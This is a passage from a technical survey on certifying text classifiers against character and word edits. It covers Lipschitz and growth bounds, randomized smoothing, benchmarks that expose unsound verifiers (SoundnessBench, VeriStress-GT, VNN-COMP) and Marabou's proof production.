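| Fake-news articles | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.3% |

The news networks' certified accuracy falls to 13.9% at radius two. The training also greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. The news networks reach 74.8%, compared with 89.5% for the normally trained network of Huang and colleagues.

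The published formula for G appears to give too small a value for insertions and deletions. In a simple example, the alphabet has two letters, with a represented as 0 and b as 1, and the window is ten characters, the size used for news. One filter subtracts the last character in the window from the first and applies a ReLU, and the model adds up the results over all windows. The embedding factor is 1 and the filter factor is 2, so by the formula one edit should change the sum by at most 2.

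In the 20-letter text that repeats "ba" ten times, the position nine places after each b either holds an a or is past the end of the text, so every b contributes 1 and the sum is 10. Inserting one a in the middle shifts the second half by one place. Four of the b's then have another b nine places later and contribute nothing, so the sum falls by 4, to 6.

This can produce a false certificate. Suppose the correct class's score is that sum, and the other class's score is 0.65 times the number of b's, which a second filter can count. Before the insertion, the scores are 10 and 6.5, so the margin is 3.5. If the formula measures vectors by their largest absolute value, one of the options in the paper, G is 3.3 and the certified radius is one. After the insertion, the scores are 6 and 6.5, so the predicted label is wrong.

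The formula is correct for replacements, because a replaced character is multiplied by each filter matrix only once. An insertion also changes the spacing between the characters on either side of it, so every window that spans the insertion can change by more than the new character's own contribution. For networks with one convolutional layer and a window of q characters, adding up the changes over these windows shows that (q + 1)/2 times the published G is a safe limit. The factor is 3 for windows of five characters and 5.5 for windows of ten.

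The example uses a hand-built network, and it doesn't show that any published certificate is false. At radius one, certified accuracy never exceeds exhaustive accuracy in the twelve groups of networks, and anyone with the data could compare the two text by text. At radius two, there is no enumeration to compare the certificates with, so they remain provisional. So does the estimate that the Charmer attack missed counterexamples for at most 4% of fake-news articles, because it relies on those certificates.

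An outsider can recompute G from the weights and the margin from one run, so they need to trust very little code beyond the theorem itself. Repeating the calculation can't reveal an error in the theorem, so that is where almost all of the trust lies. The theorem doesn't extend to transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general, and that their tokenizers merge characters into larger units before the network processes them.

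### Growth bounds

Growth-bound methods also limit how fast the output can change, but they do so separately for each coordinate of the embeddings. A growth bound matrix holds a number M_j for each coordinate j, and the slope of the output in that direction never exceeds M_j in size. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, add limits T_jk on the second derivatives, which measure how fast the slopes themselves change. If a word swap moves the coordinates by δ_j, their guarantee for an output F is

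F(x′) ≥ F(x) − Σ M_j |δ_j| − ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

The extra second-derivative term can't improve the certificate. M_j already limits the slope everywhere in the permitted region, so F can't fall by more than Σ M_j |δ_j|, and subtracting a further amount only lowers the bound. With one coordinate, M = 1, T = 0.5 and δ = 2, the slope limit alone gives a maximum fall of 2, while the combined formula gives 3. The term would help if the formula used the actual slope at x in place of M. With a slope of 0.2, the maximum fall would be 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Penalising curvature during training may still make a network more robust, but the formula doesn't prove that it does.

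Bouri and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve "certified robust accuracy" by up to 23.4%, but the figures behind that claim measure accuracy under attack. For a convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, they report 90.7% accuracy under one attack, compared with 67.3% for the growth bound matrix alone. They don't report how many texts the inequality certifies.

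Even as attack accuracies, the figures may not be comparable. The 90.7% counts only texts that the network labelled correctly before the attack. Its ordinary accuracy is 63.3%, so it labels about 57% of all texts correctly under attack. The figures for older methods may count all texts. For interval-bound training on IMDB, the paper lists 76.0% under a genetic attack, close to the 75.0% that Jia and colleagues measured over all texts. If the older growth-bound method's 67.3% also counts all texts, that method is about ten points ahead of the new one.

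For LSTMs, Bouri and colleagues compute the limits only for the last step in each reading direction. A word near the middle of the text affects the result through the state passed on from earlier steps, so limits for the last step alone don't bound its effect. An outsider could recompute the limits from the weights, but the limits still wouldn't certify the whole text.

### Voting over randomly altered copies

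Randomized smoothing makes no assumptions about the network's layers, so it works with transformers and even with models whose weights are secret. It starts from any base classifier and a rule for altering texts at random. The smoothed classifier gives a text the label that the base classifier assigns most often to altered copies of that text.

Random masking is the simplest case to prove. Take a text of n words, keep s of them, chosen at random, and hide the rest behind a mask symbol. Suppose an attacker replaces d words. If a copy happens to hide all d of them, it is identical to the corresponding copy of the original text, and the base classifier has to give both the same label. The chance of this is

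C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Let Δ be one minus this chance. Only a share Δ of the copies can differ, so the attack can lower the winning class's share of the vote by at most Δ and raise any other class's share by at most Δ. The label can't change if the winner leads by more than 2Δ.

For a text of 100 words with 10 kept, Δ is 10% for one changed word, 19% for two, 42% for five, 48% for six and 53% for seven. With two classes, a vote share of 95% is still at least 53% after five replacements, so the certified radius is five. The attacker may use any words, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 the certificate covers about 2 × 10^31 texts. Even a unanimous vote can't certify seven replacements. A larger radius requires hiding more words, which leaves the base classifier less text to go on.

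Computing the exact vote shares would require running the classifier on every possible masked copy of the text, so the verifier samples copies and computes a confidence limit. *CERT-ED* uses 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to certify it with 95% confidence. If all 4,000 votes agree, the true share is at least 99.9% at that confidence level.

The 95% confidence applies to each text separately. In a test on 1,000 texts, up to 50 could receive a false certificate on average. The true number is probably much lower, because an error in the estimated share matters only for texts close to the threshold. For all 1,000 certificates to hold at once with 95% confidence, each needs 99.995% confidence, which lowers the limit for a unanimous vote only from 99.9% to about 99.75%.

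*SAFER* (2020) applies the same idea to synonym swaps by replacing words with random synonyms. Certification is a statistical test in which the verifier must reject, for example at the 1% level, the hypothesis that the smoothed classifier is not robust. The proof assumes that a word and each of its synonyms have equally long lists of random replacements.

### Insertions, deletions and the competing methods

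RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the masking argument above. The argument fails if a single word is inserted, because every later word moves to a new position. *CERT-ED* deletes words at random and closes the gaps, so positions no longer matter. If it deletes each word with probability p, it deletes all r replaced words with probability p^r, so Δ is 1 − p^r. The paper proves that the resulting radius also holds for any mix of up to r insertions, deletions and replacements.

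Both methods used RoBERTa, a transformer, as the base classifier. In the table, the rate is the share of words hidden or deleted, and the last column is the radius that a unanimous vote would certify at that rate:

| Texts | Rate | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius | Highest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 80% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 | 3 |
| IMDB reviews | 90% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 | 6 |
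| Spam | 90% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 90% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 95% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 | 13 |

On spam and LUN, the median radius is already the highest that the rate allows, so the tie is little help in judging which method is stronger. At equal radii, CERT-ED's certificate covers more because it includes insertions and deletions.

CERT-ED reaches a radius of two words on at least half of the news texts while keeping 93.3% accuracy. That radius covers every single-character edit, because such an edit changes at most two words, by splitting one or merging two. The Lipschitz method certified only 38.8% of news texts against one character edit. However, CERT-ED's certificates are statistical, apply to the vote and guarantee only that the predicted label stays the same, not that it is correct. Certification also takes 5,000 runs per text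 instead of one.

Text-CRS, a smoothing method from 2024, has separate certificates for synonym swaps, insertions, deletions and reorderings. According to *CERT-ED*, a paper on a competing method, Text-CRS's edit-distance certificates have radius zero for any text longer than two words. *CERT-ED* therefore left Text-CRS out of its experiments, so there are no measured results comparing the two methods.

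In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) aim to certify large language models against word replacements. Their method first uses a language model to keep only the most important words. It then selects random positions to keep, fills the others with similar words, groups the resulting copies by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group. They report larger certified radii and less computation than earlier methods, but their proof doesn't seem to support these radii.

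The masking argument requires that hiding a changed word removes all information about it. CluCERT appears to fill each hidden position with a synonym of the word that was there. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the copies of the original contain synonyms of "good" in that position, and the copies of the altered text contain synonyms of "bad". A base classifier that uses only this word could switch from 100% positive votes to none, although the theorem would limit the change to 10 percentage points in a text of 100 words with 10 kept.

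The grouping step breaks the argument in another way. Suppose 52 of 100 copies form one group and vote "positive", while the other 48 form a second group and vote "negative". Counting only the larger group raises the positive share from 52% to 100%. If an attack moves three copies to the second group, that group becomes the larger one and the positive share drops to zero. CluCERT's second theorem shows that a higher vote share gives a larger radius under the formula, but not that the formula still holds after grouping.

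The bound in CluCERT also multiplies Δ by a "semantic recovery stability" factor γ between 0 and 1. A smaller γ gives a larger radius, and γ = 0 would certify any text whose winning class has a clear lead, at every radius. The value of γ therefore has to be proved for every permitted replacement, and an average over test texts isn't enough. Finally, the radius applies to changes in the shortened text. Changing one word in the original may lead the language model to keep different words, which could alter several words of the shortened text.

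### Re-checking a smoothed certificate

For RanMASK and CERT-ED, an outsider can draw new randomly changed copies of the text, collect the base classifier's votes and compute a new confidence limit. This needs only access to the base classifier and a short program that makes the random changes and applies the formula. Drawing new copies is better than replaying the recorded ones, because it also guards against someone who repeated the certification with new random numbers until a text passed. The outsider must trust the theorem, the random number generator, the confidence calculation and the rule that splits the text into words, but not the base classifier's code, provided that each answer depends only on the copy it receives.

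The certificate describes an ideal vote over all possible copies, but a real system counts only a sample of them. At the edge of the certified radius, the correct label might win the ideal vote by only 50.1% to 49.9%. A sample of 1,000 votes would then give the wrong label almost half the time, even though the certificate is valid. If the label must stay the same in practice, the system should require a larger lead when it certifies, or abstain when the sampled vote is close.

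## How can a true certificate be told from a verifier bug?

When a verifier reports that a text is robust and every attack on it fails, the text may really be robust, and the verifier may have found a proof that other tools couldn't. But a faulty verifier can produce the same output when the attacks have missed a counterexample.

The two-word classifier with margin c − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows how a small mistake can cause this. Each word is 1 or 2, so the lowest margin is c − 1 and the text is robust if c is above 1. To find the range of x₁ − x₂, a verifier has to subtract the largest x₂ from the smallest x₁, and the smallest x₂ from the largest x₁, which gives [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1]. If a programmer pairs the endpoints wrongly, the verifier computes [1 − 1, 2 − 2] = [0, 0], treats both ReLUs as always zero, and gets c as its lower limit for the margin.

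| c | True lowest margin | Correct interval limit | Faulty limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5, "unknown" | 1.5, "robust" |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2, "unknown" | 0.8, "robust" |

The faulty verifier certifies both classifiers. Its certificate for c = 1.5 happens to be correct, but its certificate for c = 0.8 is false. On c = 1.5 alone, the faulty verifier looks better than the correct one, whose result is inconclusive. Four runs of the classifier are enough to expose the fault here, but this check is impossible when the perturbation set is too large to enumerate.

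To test a verifier, one therefore needs inputs whose correct answer comes from some other source.

### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at points known only to the researchers. Each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers instead of a text, and each number may change by up to ε, which is 0.2 or 0.5. For each network, they picked ten inputs and, for each input, one such point near a corner of the permitted box, where every number has changed by at least 98% of ε.

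The training had two conflicting aims. The wrong class had to lead by 0.01 at the chosen point, and the correct class had to win at every other point that an attack tried. The loss for the first aim dropped to zero once the lead reached 0.01, because a larger lead would have made the point easier to find. For the second aim, the network trained on points from the attack's latest 300 rounds. When Zhou and colleagues used only the newest round in a test on four kinds of network, no counterexample stayed hidden.

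They then attacked the finished networks from 1,000 random starts, with 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the counterexamples were on average 0.00026 away from a correctly labelled point. A cube that extends this far in each direction fills about 10^−82 of the permitted box, so random sampling would have practically no chance of hitting it.

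Each network also has ten regular inputs without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that "robust" is always the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou. Three issued false certificates. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of inputs. Where two numbers appear, the first is for the verifier splitting the problem by the states of the network's units, and the second is for splitting it by ranges of the input.

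| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, ε = 0.2, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

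Of the 206 hidden counterexamples, 39 received a false certificate from at least one verifier. The counts matter because one of the published 100% rates is based on a single input, and a 0% rate for another average-pooling network is based on none, since no planted counterexample stayed hidden in it. An appendix on repeated runs also gives figures for average pooling that don't match the main tables, so the existence of the fault is more certain than its exact rate.

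PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no false certificates. But on the average-pooling networks they also certified none of the regular inputs, so the lack of false certificates there is little evidence that the verifiers are correct.

The 2023 version of Marabou certified all 20 regular inputs of the vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified none. Without the hidden counterexamples, which exposed its fault, Marabou would have seemed far ahead.

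### The faults behind the false certificates

Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average-pooling layer moves a window over its input by a fixed distance, called the stride, and outputs the average of the values in the window at each step. The library always treated the stride as equal to the window's width, so that windows never overlap, and gave no warning when the two differed.

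Suppose a row of five numbers is averaged with a window of three and a stride of one. The windows cover numbers 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5. The third number is in all three, so raising it by 3 raises each average by 1. A calculation that assumes a stride of three would put it in only one window and miss two thirds of its effect, so the resulting bounds can be too narrow. The auto_LiRPA developers have since fixed the fault with the help of the test cases, and both verifiers now include the fix.

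The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Marabou had a similar problem in the 2023 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, where it certified 100% of a vision-transformer benchmark in which no participant found a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

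Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a fault had to be before the benchmark detected it. In one experiment, they shrank the input box and the intervals inside the network. The planted points are within 2% of the edge of the box, so shrinking it by 3% already excludes them. Yet on the four networks in this experiment, false certificates first appeared only when the intervals had shrunk by 26% to 50%. With smaller faults, the bounds were presumably still too loose to certify anything within the time limit. In another experiment, the verifiers randomly skipped cases in their branch-and-bound search, and false certificates first appeared only when they skipped 38% to 45% of the cases. A verifier can therefore pass SoundnessBench despite a serious fault.

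### Inputs that are robust by construction

A verifier can also wrongly report that a robust input has a counterexample. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriStress-GT, a program that builds networks and inputs for which the correct answer is "robust".

One of its constructions uses the difference

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + a), with b > a.

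This difference is never negative, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. The correct class's score is the average of many such differences plus a positive constant, and every other class's score is zero, so the margin is always positive. But an interval verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately can't prove this. If s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and a = −0.1, the true difference is between 0 and 0.2, while interval arithmetic gives −0.9 to 1.1.

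Another construction uses an optimisation solver to compute the smallest change that flips the label, then sets the radius to, say, 99.9% of that size, so that the input is robust by a small margin.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 of these inputs:

| Verifier | "Robust" | "Not robust" (wrong) | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
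| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

They attribute many of the eight wrong answers to numerical tolerances, which matter most just inside the exact radius. Their statement that all 225 labels have an analytic proof is too strong. For 22 polynomial networks, the label is based on a numerical search from 50 random starting points, which found no counterexample but didn't prove that none exists. For another 31 inputs, the label depends on whether the solver computed the exact radius correctly.

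Troxell and colleagues found the more serious fault when they reversed the test and set the radius slightly above the exact value, so that a counterexample had to exist. One popular verifier, which they don't name, certified some of these inputs anyway.

To show that an input is robust, a verifier must rule out every rival class. Suppose the correct class has three rivals, and the lowest margins against them are −0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The first rival can win, so the input isn't robust. The faulty routine checked the rivals in order but returned only the last result. The third rival can't win, so the routine reported "robust". The corrected program reports "robust" only after ruling out every rival.

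SoundnessBench could not have revealed this fault, because its networks have only two classes and so only one rival class. A classifier of positive and negative film reviews would not trigger it either, but a news classifier with more than two subjects could. Changing the order of the classes is an easy test for such errors, since the order should never affect the answer.

### How the competition settles disagreements

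VNN-COMP compares verifiers on a much larger scale, but most of its inputs have no known correct answer. Under the rules in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. If tools disagree, the tool that claims a counterexample has to supply it, and the organisers run it through the network. If the counterexample is valid, every "robust" answer for that input is wrong. Troxell and colleagues write that the competition settles some numerical disagreements by majority vote, but the rules describe no such vote.

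A "robust" answer counts as correct if nobody submits a valid counterexample. This rule makes sense for a competition, but it means points are not evidence of soundness. A tool that guesses "robust" gains points on average as long as fewer than one in 16 of its guesses are refuted, since 15 correct answers offset one mistake.

How well such guesses score depends on how the benchmark's designers chose the inputs. In CIFAR100, an image benchmark, about 18% of the inputs have known counterexamples, which the designers kept to catch unsound tools. A program that always answered "robust" would lose almost 19 points per input on average. For the vision-transformer benchmark, the designers removed every input for which their attack found a counterexample, so the same program could get full marks. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that this benchmark may not reveal soundness faults.

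This is a practical concern. SobolBox, an entrant in 2025 and 2026, samples the network's outputs, uses optimisation to look for extreme values, and answers "robust" if the values it finds rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers, which are essentially failed attacks, as "high-confidence but unsound". Each earns the same 10 points as a proof.

Two benchmarks in the competition have known answers. One is a version of SoundnessBench in which every input has a counterexample. The organisers disclose this, so a tool can avoid penalties by never answering "robust" on it. Teams also choose which benchmarks to enter, and SobolBox entered SoundnessBench in neither year. The second benchmark, SAT ReLU, translates 100 formulas of propositional logic into networks, half with a solution and half without. Its answers come from logic and don't depend on any verifier, and it can expose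 both false "robust" answers and false claims of a counterexample.

Counterexamples close to the boundary are harder to judge. In a message to participants, the VNN-COMP organisers reported that some inputs in the 2025 competition were counterexamples on one machine but not on another. They published one set of results with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance, and the two rankings differed only in fifth and sixth place.

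*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the stricter rules used in 2026. A counterexample must now be exactly inside the permitted input region, and the organisers run it with fixed software versions. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still receives points, but tools that answered "robust" keep theirs too, so two contradictory answers can both score. The counterexamples in the original SoundnessBench avoid this problem if training reaches its target lead of 0.01, which is 100 times the tolerance.

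The check works well against false counterexamples. In 2026, a late bug in a new tool called Agate made it submit invalid counterexamples, which contributed to its last-place finish. Certificates have no such automatic check unless the verifier attaches a proof to each answer, and most verifiers don't.

### A text benchmark in the competition

The competition also includes safeNLP, a benchmark of sentences. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical queries. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLUs sorts these lists into two classes. The verifiers check only the small network.

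To build the perturbation sets, the designers changed characters and words in each sentence of the positive class and had a language model paraphrase it. They then drew the smallest box around the resulting points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier must show that the network labels every point in the box as positive. The benchmark has 1,080 such tasks, each with a 20-second limit. All seven tools ranked in 2025 and all 13 ranked in 2026 entered it.

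Although safeNLP starts from sentences, a counterexample is a list of 30 numbers and may not correspond to any sentence. It refutes a verifier that certified the whole box, but it doesn't show that the classifier mislabels a real text. A valid certificate covers a new paraphrase only if the paraphrase's point falls inside the box. Each box contains the points of its altered sentences by construction, so running the network on those points is a simple extra test. If the network mislabels one of them, any certificate for that box is false.

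### Enumeration as a test for text verifiers

Enumeration provides known answers for ordinary text classifiers, without specially trained networks. A tester chooses texts with small perturbation sets, such as keyboard typos at radius one or two, and runs both the enumerator and the verifier on them. If the verifier certifies a text for which the enumerator finds a counterexample z, either one of the programs is faulty or they are using different perturbation sets or classifiers. The counterexample helps to locate the problem:

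1. Check z against the written edit rules. If the rules don't permit it, the fault is in the enumerator.
2. Check whether the embeddings of z are in the region that the verifier used. If they aren't, that region leaves out a permitted text, perhaps because of a missing synonym or a difference in preprocessing.
3. Run z through the network and compare the values at each layer with the verifier's intervals. The first interval that excludes the true value shows where the calculation went wrong, or that the verifier loaded different weights.
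4. If every interval contains the true value, look at the last step, in which the verifier turns the bounds into a verdict.

In the two-word example with c = 0.8, the text (1, 2) is a counterexample. It is in both the perturbation set and the verifier's region, but x₁ − x₂ is −1, which is outside the faulty interval [0, 0], so the error is in the subtraction. In the verifier that returned only the result for the last rival, the fault would show up in step 4.

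Comparing verdicts can expose a false certificate only on texts that are not robust. The network that Huang and colleagues trained with interval bounds labels 74.2% of 1,821 film reviews correctly, and 73.1% are robust to three typos. That leaves only about 20 correctly labelled reviews on which the test could expose a false certificate, besides the reviews that the network mislabels before any change.

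Comparing the verifier's lower limit with the true lowest margin m* is a much more sensitive test. A lower limit above m* is wrong even if both numbers are positive. For c = 1.5, the faulty verifier's verdict is correct, but its lower limit is 1.5 and the true lowest margin is 0.5. One measured margin below the limit is enough to prove the fault, so the test also works with samples from sets that are too large to enumerate. ACT, a verifier that entered VNN-COMP in 2026, compares its own bounds with sampled runs of the network in the same way.

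When a verifier reports only a verdict, the tester can create a known counterexample by subtracting a constant from the correct class's score. If enumeration gives m* = 0.31, subtracting 0.32 lowers every margin by that amount, so the input with the lowest margin, now −0.01, becomes a counterexample. If the verifier still certifies the text, the certificate is false. Any text that enumeration has shown to be robust can be used this way. In the two-word example, subtracting 0.7 from the margin turns the robust classifier with c = 1.5 into the one with c = 0.8, which has a counterexample.

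A report of such a test should state how often the verifier returned "robust", because a verifier that always returns "unknown" passes without issuing any certificates to check. If the verifier issues 1,000 certificates for randomly chosen texts and enumeration confirms all of them, the rate of false certificates on similar texts at the same radius is at most about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

### What these tests can miss

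A verifier that agrees with enumeration at a small radius can still be wrong at a larger one, because some bugs have no effect until several edits combine. For example, a program that fails to scale Huang and colleagues' simplex by the radius is still correct at radius one, where the factor is 1, so enumerating single edits won't reveal the bug. At radius two, the program's region can exclude texts with two edits, and its certificates can be false.

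Texts with small sets may also differ from those the verifier will later certify. They tend to be shorter, so they won't reveal a fault in how it handles long texts. It makes sense to vary the number of classes, the text length and the type of layer as well as the radius, because each documented fault needed a particular setup, with overlapping windows in one case and several rival classes in another.

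Even a complete enumeration may not reveal that a bound is unsound. In the earlier example with embeddings (0, 1) and (1, 0), both permitted words have a margin of 0.5, but the margin at the corner (1, 1) of the box is −0.5. A verifier that returns a lower bound of 0.4 for the whole box is therefore wrong, but enumeration finds no text with a margin below 0.4.

The classifier is robust here, as claimed, because neither permitted word is a counterexample, but the same fault could produce a false certificate for another network or list of words. A test of the verifier should therefore include points in the box that don't correspond to any text, such as its corners. An attack that moves freely through the embedding space is useful for this, even though its results don't count as counterexamples to the classifier's robustness on text.

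### When several verifiers agree

Agreement between verifiers is stronger evidence if they have little in common. Suppose two verifiers each falsely certify 1% of the inputs that have a counterexample. If their errors are independent, both do so for only 0.01% of these inputs. If the errors come from a library they share, both falsely certify the same 1%, so the second verifier catches none of the first one's errors.

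The average-pooling fault is one such shared error. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, with splitting by unit states, both certified all ten inputs with hidden counterexamples in the two affected networks. PyRAT neither certified nor refuted any of them. Someone comparing the three tools would have seen two "robust" answers and no answer that contradicted them. An "unknown" or a timeout neither supports nor contradicts a certificate, so the lack of disagreement was no evidence that the certificates were true.

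Tools that are listed separately can share code or methods. In the 2026 competition, SuperSimple uses auto_LiRPA, as α,β-CROWN does. The new tool n2v is a Python successor to NNV by the same group. Bright has its own code but implements published methods that α,β-CROWN also uses, so it would avoid a coding error in auto_LiRPA but not an error in the theory behind those methods. If the Lipschitz formula gives too small a value for insertions, as it appears to, two correct implementations of it would issue the same false certificates.

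The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Its ranking shows that it solves many tasks, but the score penalises only errors that another tool exposes.

Enumeration and a bounding verifier are a better pair for cross-checking because they work so differently, as long as they don't share faulty preprocessing code or a faulty keyboard table.

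## Can a verifier supply a proof that others can check?

Testing a verifier on inputs with known answers can expose bugs, but it can't show that a particular certificate is true. For that, the verifier has to supply a proof with its answer by recording, as it searches, why each case contains no counterexample. A small checker then confirms the recorded reasons without repeating the search. If the record passes, the certificate holds even if the verifier has bugs, because the checker doesn't rely on how the verifier found the proof.

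### Two leaves instead of four texts

The two-word classifier from the earlier sections has a very short proof of this kind. Its margin is m = 1.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ represent the words and are each 1 or 2. The verifier lets x₁ and x₂ be any real numbers from 1 to 2 and looks for a point with m ≤ 0. Methods for linear constraints can't handle a ReLU directly, so the verifier splits the problem by the sign of the first ReLU's input, x₁ − x₂.

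In the case x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU returns x₁ − x₂. The second returns 0, because its input can't be positive. A counterexample would therefore need 1.5 − (x₁ − x₂) ≤ 0, which is the third of these constraints:

- x₁ ≤ 2
- −x₂ ≤ −1
- −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.5

Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. Any point that satisfied all three constraints would also satisfy their sum, so no such point exists. The case x₁ ≤ x₂ works the same way with the two words exchanged.

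The whole proof is a tree with one split and two leaves, which replace the four texts an enumerator would run through the classifier. If each word could take 100 different values between 1 and 2, there would be 10,000 texts, but the tree would still have only two leaves.

Here it was enough to add each constraint once. In general, each leaf of a proof tree lists multipliers, called Farkas coefficients, that combine the constraints into a contradiction. For linear constraints, Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Finding them may take a lot of work, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

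The faulty verifier from the previous section also certified the classifier with 0.8 in place of 1.5, but it could not have supplied a valid proof. The third constraint would be −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.8, and the sum would be 0 ≤ 0.2, which is true. No other multipliers would give a contradiction, because x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 satisfy all three constraints.

### How Marabou writes its proofs

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce proof trees. They knew of no other verifier that could produce such proofs at the time. Marabou is one of the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues later tested.

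Marabou describes a network by a list of equations and a lower and upper bound for each variable. The leaf above needs the equation

m − 1.5 + x₁ − x₂ = 0.

With m ≤ 0, x₁ ≤ 2 and x₂ ≥ 1, the left side is at most 0 − 1.5 + 2 − 1 = −0.5, so it can't be zero. The proof stores only one multiplier per equation. The checker uses the multipliers to combine the equations, then finds the maximum of the left side by taking the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative coefficient.

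The second ReLU's output of 0 does not follow from linear constraints alone, so Marabou records this step as a lemma. It supplies multipliers that prove x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0, then names the rule it applies: if a ReLU's input is at most 0, so is its output. The checker accepts only rules from a list fixed in advance.

Marabou may also tighten bounds thousands of times in one search, often using bounds that it has already tightened. Storing a separate proof for each step would take too much memory, so Marabou stores two lists of multipliers for each variable, one for the current lower bound and one for the upper. For example, suppose b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = b₁ and b₂ = −2f₁, with x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1. Marabou might first find b₁ ≥ 1, then f₁ ≥ 1, and then b₂ ≤ −2. The stored multipliers combine the three equations into b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, which gives b₂ ≤ −2 directly from the original bounds, so the proof can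 leave out the steps in between.

The checker then works through the tree:

1. It compares the equations and bounds at the root with the original problem.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two cases of a ReLU in the network.
3. It checks the multipliers and the rule of each lemma.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the result can't be zero.

Step 2 catches skipped cases, a fault that SoundnessBench often misses. In a proof tree, the checker would notice even one missing branch.

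### The collision-avoidance tests

Isac and colleagues tested their proofs on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, one property in this benchmark is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

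Testing four properties on each network gave 180 problems. Marabou reported that 113 of them had no counterexample, and its proofs for these contained 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per problem. With 300 ReLUs per network, the worst case would be 2^300 leaves, so Marabou ruled out nearly all of the possible cases in large groups.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 of the 113 problems. The verdict on a rejected leaf may still be right and only the multipliers wrong, for instance because of rounding errors. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose logic solver that is less prone to arithmetic errors. It confirmed that none contained a counterexample, taking less than 20 seconds on each.

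Producing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by an average of 5.7%. That figure probably understates the full slowdown, because the experiments ran without several of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, which could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also don't cover the preprocessing step, in which Marabou simplifies the problem, so checking them would not reveal an error there.

Checking a proof was faster than solving the problem "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about one third or about two thirds of the solving time.

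Each leaf of the proof is short, but there may be exponentially many leaves. Isac and colleagues note that if a method could always avoid this, NP would equal coNP.

### A checker that is itself proved correct

The original checker is a C++ program, and nobody had proved it correct. It also uses floating-point numbers, which round the result of each operation. If the multipliers in a leaf give a sum that is really 10^−17 but rounds to −10^−17, the checker accepts a contradiction that doesn't exist. The checker is much simpler than Marabou, but users still had to trust its code and arithmetic.

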